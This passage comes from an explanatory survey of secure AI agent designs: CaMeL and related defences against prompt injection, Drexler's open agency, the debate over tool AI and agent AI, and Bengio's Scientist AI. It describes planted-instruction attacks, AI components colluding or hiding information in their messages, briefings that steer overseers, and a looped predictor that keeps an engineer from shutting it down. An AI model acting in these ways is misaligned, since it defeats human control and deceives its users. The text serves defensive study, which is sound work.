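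The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds: *Sources* record where a value came from, and *Readers* record who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their origins. In this example the tags might be:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
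| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `title` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, and the notes that supplied its title | The people it is shared with |

This is provenance tracking. The interpreter computes the tags from the program itself, so it doesn't need a model to detect suspicious values.

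Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary function that examines the arguments and their tags and then allows or denies the call. A policy for sending email could be:

```
def send_email_policy(to, attachment):
    if is_trusted(to) and may_read(to, attachment):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("Unknown recipient, or one who may not read this document")
```

Bob's address would count as trusted if the user had typed it into the request. Here it came from a file that other people can edit, so the call fails the policy unless the user has already listed the address as trusted. If the call fails, the system can show the user the address and ask for approval.

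The tags record where a value came from but not whether it is correct. If the user alone wrote the notes and mistyped the address, `is_trusted` could still return true. The notes could also name the wrong document, and if Bob may read that one too, the policy allows the agent to send it.

The split also benefits privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be enough for the extraction. The company that hosts the planner would then see the request but not the notes.

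### What the interpreter fixes

CaMeL protects a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. A run has this property if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the interpreter enforces |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A person | Nothing |
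| The next step | The planner, in advance | Only steps and branches in the program can run |
| The instructions each reasoner gets | The planner, in advance | The prompts stay as written, with outside text filling the blanks |
| Which result is accepted | The quarantined model, by supplying a value | The value must have the declared type |
| When to stop | The planner, in advance | The run ends with the program |
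| What the system is permitted to do | The authors of the policies; a person for exceptions | A check before each tool call |

Outside data can still affect which steps of the program run. If the planner had written "if the notes show that Bob has left, send the document to his manager", the notes would determine whether the document goes to Bob or his manager. They couldn't add a third recipient or a new kind of action, because those steps aren't in the program.

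The interpreter is as passive as Bernstein's scheduler, but it runs control code written by a model, like the functions that models add to OpenProgram. CaMeL depends on the model writing that code before outside data are read. Sakana's Conductor also finishes its plan before any worker starts, but it can tell later workers to do whatever an earlier one assigns, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model can't assign anything.

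### Six patterns for limiting outside text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which Debenedetti co-wrote, places CaMeL in a catalogue of six designs. The designs share the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What outside text can still affect |
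|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model decides |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before seeing any results | What goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls without tools each read one document and return something limited, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
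| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles outside values by name only | The values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | The values, and which written branch runs |
| Context minimisation | The shell deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Results from tools; the aim is to limit text in the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use CaMeL as their example of the "code, then execute" pattern. In the dual-LLM pattern, they call the ordinary software between the two models the orchestrator. By the definition used here, that software shares the orchestrator role with the privileged model, which decides what runs.

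"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, so its six patterns all deliberately limit the tasks an agent can do. A customer service chatbot that only chooses among three links can use an action selector and lose very little usefulness. For a software engineering agent, the paper found only the dual-LLM pattern suitable.

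### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It also repeats tasks with instructions planted in the data. *AgentSys* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo alongside an undefended agent.

| | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Planted instructions that worked, undefended | Planted instructions that worked, CaMeL |
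|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| *Kairos* | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |

In a third test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL's released code completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and the attacker succeeded in none of the 629 runs with planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". These results support that claim for security, but with CaMeL the agents failed more than half of the tasks they could do without it.

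All three papers propose rival designs, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL. Its results depend a good deal on the setup, because a planner that never receives a tool's output needs the output's format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include the format, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done before them.

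Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks, with no planted instructions. It completed 49. In 22 others, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the remaining 26, so they stopped up to a quarter of these harmless requests.

Better policies would help, but they are hard to write. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses CaMeL's rule for sending money, which requires the recipient to come from the user's own request. This rule would block a request to "pay the bill in this email", because the account details are in the email. But it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so if the user asks to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, the agent could send the wrong amount.

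*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows how much the choice of policy can affect task success. With the same enforcement software, GPT-4o completed 62.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2% under another. Neither policy was CaMeL's, but the 29-point gap is nearly as large as the whole loss in *AgentSys*.

User approval can let a task continue when a policy would otherwise block it, but each request interrupts the user. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start approving all of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has a model plan in ways that need fewer approvals, while code that tracks the data determines when approval is necessary, so the model can't skip a required approval. The paper notes that such checks can replace human approval only for security. A person may still need to judge whether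 an action is what they wanted.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

No improvement in policies would help with a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the planner can't write the steps without reading the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define this kind of dependence. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the outside data are *d*. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for all possible data:

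⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

If one possible list contains "pay the electricity bill" and another contains "book a meeting room", no single sequence of tool calls solves both, so the task is data-dependent. Strictly speaking, Bob's request is also data-dependent, because a different address makes a different tool call. CaMeL can handle that difference with a variable and a choice the planner foresaw with a branch, but it cannot carry out steps that exist only in the data.

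Foreseeing the branches can take a lot of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and windows that may be open, without seeing the screen. An average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. Foerster and colleagues left out the policies because the effect of a `click` depends on what is under the cursor.

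Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, make the strongest case against fixed plans. In one example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address it planned to use no longer exists. An ordinary agent would look up the new address, while a strict CaMeL agent would keep repeating the failed call. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, since each failed test determines what to look at next. *SPA* (2026), another plan-first design, has the planner describe an abstract tool and later matches it to an installed one. That might help when a service changes, but execution stops if no tool matches.

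Xiang and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so the benchmark understates this problem. Such tasks can therefore explain at most about six points of the 33-point loss in *AgentSys*. The rest must have other causes, such as strict policies, poor programs and missing format descriptions. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks that change along the way, GPT-4o did much worse with every defence tested than with none.

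Xiang and colleagues would let the orchestrator revise its plan if a second model approved each change. The second model would see a structured description of the change instead of the outside text that prompted it. They accept that this gives up a formal guarantee. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft kept a formal guarantee in their system, FIDES, by making permissions depend on what the planner has read. FIDES runs the planner in a loop and hides untrusted results in variables. If the planner looks inside a variable, its context then counts as untrusted, and the policies may block consequential actions. With GPT-4o and policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more.

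### Passing instructions to subagents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. The subagent's planner treats its parent's message as a trusted request, but the parent's program may have inserted a value from outside data into that message. The subagent's planner then reads a value that the parent's planner never read, and that value can change the program the subagent writes. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted data source has this gap.

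The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegation into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so outside values can only be passed as variables, with their tags attached. On AssetOpsBench, which tests an orchestrator with four subagents, CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost less, at 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

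On a version of AgentDojo with subagents, planted instructions worked in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. But almost all the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any defence, the rate was 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may only be resistant to the particular instructions in the benchmark. The benchmark can therefore no longer show whether the strongest models need CaMeL, and the case for using it with them depends on its guarantee.

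The rule about messages would also prevent much of what current orchestrators do. The lead agent in Anthropic's Research system reads its subagents' findings and then writes tasks for new subagents. Under multi-CaMeL, it would have to write those tasks before any search had returned a result.

### An intact plan and a good plan

A plan can have control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data haven't changed it, and still be a bad plan. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, all 22 programs that missed the user's aim were intact, though a stronger planner would probably have avoided some of those failures.

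A plan can also do exactly what the user asked and still be a mistake. In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of a security analyst. The user suspected a computer was compromised and asked the model to skip the required approval and disconnect it from the network, because time was short. The resulting plan omitted required checks, and a simplified version of CaMeL let it run. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they aren't suited to rules about the whole plan, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed".

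The same would apply if training had given the planner a goal of its own, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues raise. CaMeL would protect that planner's program from interference as well as it protects any other program, and only the policies would restrict what the program did.

Writing the program first does create an opportunity to check it. *CaMeLoT* translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through them, before any tool runs. The rule about approval becomes

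**AG**(isolate the computer ⇒ approval already requested)

where **AG** means "at every point on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries again. *CaMeLoT* caught all seven of the unsafe plans that its developers wrote to test it, while the simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express, so this result was expected. A ReAct loop couldn't have a check like this at all, because it has no complete plan to examine before it acts.

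Someone still has to write the rules. *CaMeLoT* can also use a model to propose requirements from the user's request, such as "do *b* only after *a*", which code then translates into logic. This could catch a plan that leaves out a step. But if the model and the planner misread the request in the same way, the wrong plan will pass.

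## Drexler's open agency: planning, choosing and acting in separate roles

CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that writes the plan, but that model still writes the only plan. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, suggested dividing the work further, with several systems proposing plans, others criticising them, and separate systems carrying out the chosen plan. A month later he added that people should choose the plan. He was joining an older dispute about whether a highly capable AI needs to act or could just give advice.

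### Tools that only advise

In 2012 a research charity called the Singularity Institute hoped to design a safe goal for an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%, even if 100 leading experts had checked the goal. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

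His alternative was a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. For Karnofsky, a tool and an agent have the same first step and differ only in the second:

```
best = the action with the highest score, given the data

tool:   explain(best, likely results, alternatives)
agent:  execute(best)
```

This assumes that intelligence works by considering and scoring actions first, then performing one as a separate step. If so, programmers can leave out that last step. Karnofsky found this premise intuitive but wasn't highly confident in it. He also assumed that considering and scoring actions wouldn't give the program a goal for what the user does next, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

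Karnofsky considered the objection that a tool may need more data, and that collecting data is already a way of acting. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing a particular kind of request once experience had shown it to be safe. He also considered the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He thought such a person would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against reckless builders.

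Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He left open whether an advisory system might be the best design, but argued that most of the difficulty lies in getting the system to explain its advice. When a chess program recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. When a system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people can't confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could require plans that people understand, but then the program has to choose its explanations by predicting their effect on the user. If it scores them by how well things turn out, a false explanation that leads the user to a good result will score higher than a true one that the user ignores.

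This is a strong reply to Karnofsky's second assumption, because a program that picks its words for their effect on the user is already acting on the user. A fixed display like a road map avoids the problem, but only for plans simple enough to be shown that way.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally checks with a person before acting. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without human advice, because getting it would be more trouble than it was worth. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider all of its user's resources, including itself. If the tool is the most capable of these, it may recommend a plan that puts it in charge.

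### Gwern's case for agents

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will beat tools commercially and also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument rests on the premises that users want results rather than advice, that people are slow, and that they contribute less as AI improves. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. The human role shrank this way in chess. When people and computers played as teams, people at first chose most of the moves, then picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may delay agents but expects the commercial pressure to continue.

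The argument about intelligence has a short proof. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so every strategy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. If *V* measures how well a strategy π does at a task, then

max<sub>π ∈ agents</sub> *V*(π) ≥ max<sub>π ∈ tools</sub> *V*(π)

Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The gains come from choosing what to compute and what to learn from. A program locating a boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length needs on the order of 1,000 randomly placed examples. If it can choose where to look, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs about 10. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in a collection of human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

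But "action" has a very broad meaning in this argument. It includes choosing which part of a picture to examine, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on, as well as moving a robot's arm. Most of these choices have no direct effect outside the computer. A laboratory could let a system choose its own training examples without letting it spend money. So the argument is a good reason to expect systems that manage their own computing and data, but a much weaker reason to let them act in the world, except where the necessary data can only come from acting. The inequality is also no evidence of safety, because *V* counts harm only if somebody has included it in the score. The commercial argument is harder to answer, because it applies directly to spending money, sending orders and everything else that people might want to approve.

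### General ability from many services

Both sides of this dispute mostly had in mind a single system that either advises or acts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead described a collection of services, each performing some task such as translation or engineering design, and called this model comprehensive AI services. The collection can be fully general without containing a general agent, provided that one of the services develops new services. If a region needs landslide forecasts and no such service exists, development services can assemble the data, then train and test a forecaster.

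The same arrangement could speed up AI research. Services that automate parts of the research would produce better services, which would automate more of it. No component would have to rewrite itself. People could order agents as products, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

Drexler also argued that strong optimisation can make a system safer if its task has limits. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because engineers optimised it for speed. If a system's score counts only results within a set time and area, and penalises resource use and side effects, then abilities unrelated to the task are wasteful and optimisation will tend to remove them. His example was an efficient translation system, which will never plan a vehicle's path.

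That example is out of date, since one general language model can now do both. By 2023 Drexler had adjusted the argument so that the limits came from a model's role, meaning the task, inputs and permissible actions that people give it, regardless of what else it could do. He stressed that models can divide the labour without each being competent only at its own part, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

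The part of the 2019 argument about communication between components has lasted better. A neural network's parameters are hard to read, but people can control and monitor what passes between components, and a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. If a system that organises food production starts using services for synthesising nerve poisons, those requests should raise an alarm even though nobody can easily read the system's internal workings.

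### One project in separate roles

In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler wrote that "choice is a human function", with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options. He also wanted the models to work in episodes, each starting from the same fixed model and leaving no memory unless the role needs one that people can inspect. A model could write a twenty-year plan in a ten-minute episode and take no part in carrying it out.

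Drexler thought the design was best suited to large projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory or deploying a communication system. In an invented example, a county council wants to bring fast internet to 900 homes in three remote villages within 18 months and for at most £2 million.

The council writes down the goal and the limits. Code sends them to several planning models in separate calls and collects 40 plans, some based on cable, others on radio masts or satellites. Separate critics then examine the plans for cost, terrain and planning law, and recommend three with reasons. The council picks one of the plans with masts but approves only its first stage, one mast serving 50 homes for £100,000.

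Other models carry out that stage. One can spend up to £60,000 with approved suppliers, and another books the crews. Once the mast is running, a monitoring model compares connection speeds with the forecast and reports that trees are blocking the signal to 20 homes. The council adds this finding to the original request and asks for new plans, several of which combine masts with cable.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits it |
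|---|---|---|
| The goal | The council | Nothing in the software |
| The next step | A planner proposes the stages and the council approves each one; the working agents choose the details | The approved stage |
| The instructions each reasoner gets | Programmers write templates for planners and critics; the chosen plan supplies the working agents' tasks | The council can change the plan |
| Which result is accepted | The council | It sees mainly what the critics recommend |
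| When to stop | The council, after each stage | Code stops spending when the time or money runs out |
| What the system is permitted to do | The council sets budgets and suppliers | Code enforces them |

One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* rightly objected that Drexler makes the alternative look worse than it is, because developers could also give a single agent a budget, a deadline and a plan that people can read. Magentic-UI has such a plan. But a single agent can't keep planning, choosing and acting separate. In an open agency, the planner that proposed masts can't order any, and the model that orders equipment can't change the plan. To divert the project, a planner would have to write the diversion into a plan, where critics and the council could find it. Even a mistake that everyone misses costs at most £100,000 before the next review. Drexler considers this tolerance of faults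 perhaps the most important feature, because it allows people to use models that usually, but not always, do what people want.

The name "open agency" also covers other designs. In December 2022, davidad published an early draft of one, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He has since replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI, which he still regards as an open agency architecture.

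### Agency in the whole

No single model in the broadband project is responsible for bringing internet to the villages, yet the project pursues that goal and changes its plan when the trees get in the way. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, the whole arrangement is an agent, because it would adopt a different plan if its actions had different effects. The council is part of that agent, but the loop would still pass the test if a program replaced the council.

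A commenter on *Role Architectures* argued that training a large model takes hundreds of engineers, but one developer can write a short script that chains calls to it, and most of the agency comes from that "tiny bit of glue code". Inspecting each model separately could therefore miss the agent altogether.

Drexler claimed more narrowly that a system made of rational agents need not behave like a single agent maximising a single goal. That is true, but it leaves open what such a system will do instead. Another commenter pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Decent people can work for a company that does harm. Drexler's report lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study.

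He also described how a system could acquire a goal that none of its components has. People keep using systems whose output appeals to them and drop the rest. If the council in the broadband project tends to choose confident plans with low estimates, developers will keep the planners that write them. After enough projects, the system will be good at winning approval, even though no model had that goal. Drexler calls this incentive to appeal to people irreducible and warns that its effects can be harmful. A commenter who expected immense pressure towards larger budgets seems to have had something similar in mind.

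One reader compared open agency to bureaucracy as the sociologist Max Weber described it, in which officials have fixed responsibilities within a hierarchy, follow general rules they can learn, and keep written records. Both are ways to get bounded work out of capable agents without trusting any of them with everything. Bureaucracies show that this can work on a very large scale, but they are also well known for defending their budgets and continuing after their purpose is gone.

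Weber's official has a post for life, a salary and a career to protect. A model that works in episodes has no career, so it lacks one of the reasons officials have to resist change. That difference favours Drexler's proposal, but the model also lacks the experience that makes a long-serving official useful. Developers who want that experience will be tempted to add long-term memory, which Drexler acknowledged would readily break the limits he was relying on.

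### Competition and the pace of human choice

The council's reviews take time, and Gwern's commercial argument implies that somebody will eventually remove them. Suppose the project takes 78 weeks, including four for the council to read and decide. Removing the reviews would save about 5% of that time, and few councils would give up control for so little. But if AI and better equipment cut the rest of the work to four weeks, the reviews would take up half the project, and removing them would double its speed.

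Drexler replied that competition gives surprisingly little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. He said some tactical situations require faster responses than people can manage, but people could still choose the strategy at their own pace from excellent options the systems had prepared. That seems right for a broadband network, where taking four weeks to decide does much less harm than building the wrong thing, but it is less convincing when a rival is making the same decisions without waiting.

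The hardest case is defence against a hostile AI, and several commenters doubted that an open agency could react in time. Drexler's answer in 2019 was that a society could build strong security systems and decide what they may do before an attack, so that nobody has to deliberate during one. In effect, people would make the decision in advance and write it as a rule, as the author of a passive orchestrator does. The quality of the defence would then depend on how well they had foreseen the attack.

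The discussion of *The Open Agency Model* shows how easily people can lose the role of choosing the plan. One commenter complained that the people in Drexler's diagram would slow everything down. Another replied that the arrows for evaluation and implementation bypass the people, so a model of human preferences could do the evaluating, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the compute of a single model. The first commenter then withdrew the complaint. Neither remarked that this solution would have a model choose the plan. Drexler did not state that people should choose until the next post.

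### Collusion between the parts

A planner that can design a factory might be dangerous by itself, particularly if training had given it goals of its own. Drexler would rely on the other roles to catch it. In the 2019 report he also considered a near-worst case, in which developers are about to build powerful systems they can't trust. He suggested returning to an earlier, harmless version and having diverse systems compete to build the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. Compression would remove geography, history and other knowledge that a dangerous plan would need. Today's language models, by contrast, owe much of their ability to such knowledge.

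Both safeguards fail if the systems cooperate against the people using them. Drexler argued that such collusion is fragile. The systems would differ in their knowledge and roles, planners would compete with each other, and critics would compete to find flaws. Critics would have no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't let a bad plan through in return for a later favour. A commenter compared the systems to 10 or 20 prisoners who have never met and are questioned separately. Any lie that the others contradict goes into the log, and people will stop using a model they catch lying.

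The comparison depends on the prisoners being strangers. Drexler says his design specifies roles, not the systems that fill them, so a developer could save money by using one model throughout. The critics would then share the planner's blind spots, and an observer would find it hard to tell shared blind spots from collusion. Separation can also fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that METR investigated. Drexler's conditions may well prevent collusion where they hold, but developers have to create and maintain them.

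One commenter expected that AI systems writing to each other in English would learn to hide information from people in their messages, and that more training would make this worse. Drexler agreed that using English doesn't guarantee that people will understand the messages. He would still accept unreadable messages between the models that develop and test proposals, because the final plan has to specify concrete actions and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. This weakens his case against collusion, because it is much harder to verify that planners and testers aren't coordinating if they can exchange messages that nobody can read.

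### Power over the shortlist

The council makes the final choice, but only among the plans the critics have selected. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* estimated that picking one of *N* plans provides only log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information about what people want. Even somebody who could read four billion plans would supply only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes.

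Selecting one of the council's 40 plans takes log<sub>2</sub> 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. The critics supplied log<sub>2</sub>(40/3) ≈ 3.7 of those bits by narrowing the 40 plans to three, and the council supplied the remaining log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 by choosing one of the three. By this measure, the critics did more than twice as much of the selecting as the council. The planners determined everything the 40 plans had in common.

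The commenter recommended feedback instead of selection. If people compared four billion plans in pairs and the planners responded each time, the comparisons would yield two billion bits. Drexler's design already allows for some of this, since the council revises its request after every stage. The calculation also measures only how precisely people can steer. Blocking a plan takes much less information, since a refusal of at most one bit can stop any plan.

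A refusal is useful only if the council knows what to refuse, and that depends on whoever writes the summary. Gwern, citing Stuart Armstrong, warns that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. A model that merges the critics' reports into a three-page briefing could therefore control the outcome without making the decision itself. Drexler doesn't explain in either of his 2023 posts how to combine the reports.

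The safest answer is probably to give that job to simple code. It could deliver each critic's report unmerged, along with a few of the rejected plans picked at random. Suppose the critics wrongly dismissed 10 of the 37 plans they rejected. If the council reads two of the 37, the chance that it sees at least one of the 10 is

1 − (27/37) × (26/36) ≈ 47%

Over five such projects the chance rises to about 96%, though someone on the council would still have to recognise a good plan.

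Drexler would also let models arrange the roles. That would save effort, but a single model could then decide both which models criticise which others and what reaches the council. A person would need to review that arrangement at least as carefully as any plan it produced.

### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 adopted

Drexler was right that general models could fill specialised roles with little extra work. In the systems described so far, the planner and the checker are often the same model with different prompts. Shells also commonly limit steps, time or tools. Far fewer systems produce competing plans. Land's puzzle solver comes closest, but no person chooses among its attempts.

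Of the roles Drexler separated, the human's choice among plans has fared worst. Most of the model-run orchestrators choose their own plans, and even where human review is available, as in Microsoft's Agent Framework, it isn't always on by default. Drexler was also wrong to expect, in 2019, that developers would find no compelling value in general agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the laboratories are trying to make their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, as Gwern predicted.

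## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals and the loop that queries it

Drexler's open agency gives each model only part of a job, to limit what it can do if it has goals of its own. Scientist AI is a proposal to build a model without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and whose training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design.

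### Theories first, then probabilities

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, each a set of causes and effects expressed in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, with more weight on those that are short and fit the data well. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory and *L*(*T*) its length in bits, the weight of a theory is

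*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2<sup>−*L*(*T*)</sup> · *P*(*D* | *T*)

and the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> *P*(*T* | *D*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *T*)

Suppose several factory workers have fallen ill and there are only two theories. The first, that they caught a virus, takes 10 bits to state. The second, that an additive gives off toxic fumes when heated, takes 12 bits, so it starts with a quarter of the weight. But the pattern of illness has a probability of 0.02 under the first theory and 0.12 under the second. Multiplying each starting weight by that probability gives 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 for the virus and 1 × 0.12 = 0.12 for the fumes, or 40% and 60% of the total. If heating another batch would make somebody ill with probability 1% under the first theory and 50% under the second, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 30.4%. A system that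 had settled on the virus would answer 1%. Ordinary training does little to keep a network from settling on one explanation.

No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The world model can generate as many training examples as the developers' computing power allows. Since each question has one correct probability for a given set of data and starting weights on the theories, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate.

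Text is awkward data for this purpose because people lie, make mistakes and express wishes. A language model learns to continue text as its writers would have, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labeling every source before training. A web page claiming that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true. A user can then ask whether something is true instead of what a person would say about it.

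### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio and colleagues (2025) break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers give one category twice the weight of another.

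They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its only action is to output a probability. At the end of ideal training, only one probability is correct for a given query, so the AI can't choose an answer for the effect it would have.

To keep the predictor from acquiring goals, training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never selects a predictor based on the effects of its answers. Keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts in use could break this rule. A forecast that a restaurant will be empty can keep customers away and so come true, and developers would end up favouring versions whose forecasts influence events in this way. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper therefore requires training on a fixed set of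 data. Later observations can be added for a new training run, but nobody may choose between versions by measuring how their answers turned out. This rule applies to the developers as well as the algorithm, and a company that normally withdraws products its customers dislike would find it hard to follow.

### The agent made by looping a predictor

A short program can put back what the training left out.

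```
history = []
repeat until predict(goal + " has happened", history) > 0.99:
    options = list_possible_actions(goal, history)
    action  = the option with the highest
              predict(goal + " will happen", history + option)
    result  = run(action)
    history.add(action, result)
```

Here `goal` is a line of text, such as "the shop's revenue has doubled". The predictor answers each question honestly and has no goal of its own. The code follows rules its author wrote in advance, so on its own it is as passive as Bernstein's scheduler. Together they work towards the goal and switch to a different action when one stops helping, so a whole run passes the causal test about as clearly as a ReAct loop does.

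Each ingredient of agency comes from a different part of the program. The predictor supplies the intelligence, `run` supplies the affordances, and the line of text and the word "highest" together supply the goal. If the author changed "highest" to "lowest", the same predictor would help keep the shop's revenue from doubling.

This is an improvement on an orchestrator trained by reward, because anyone can read and edit the goal. But reading the goal doesn't reveal what the program will do to achieve it. Suppose the predictor correctly estimates a 90% chance of doubling revenue if the program keeps running and 60% if an engineer switches it off for repairs. An action that keeps the engineer away will score higher than one that lets her in, even though the goal doesn't mention self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues warn that such subgoals are useful for almost any goal. Honest predictions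 don't remove these subgoals, and a better predictor would be better at finding them.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat the loop mainly as a form of misuse. They note that a user could build one deliberately or by accident, and that feeding in new observations could make the system aware of its own situation. They propose technical guardrails, security around access to the model, and laws. They say technical measures alone won't be enough.

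The 2026 paper treats the loop as a more ordinary part of the design. In it, Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be agentic even if its predictor isn't, and that any agency a task requires should be in explicit code that people can audit. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, likewise assigns searching and tool use to separate code. But the paper's safety argument covers only the predictor's own misalignment, not the safety of agentic programs built on top of it, so it supports few conclusions about the orchestrator.

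### A threshold for harm

The main protection for such programs is a guardrail, which uses the predictor a second time. Before an action runs, code queries the predictor for the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The guardrail can also check actions from a different agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

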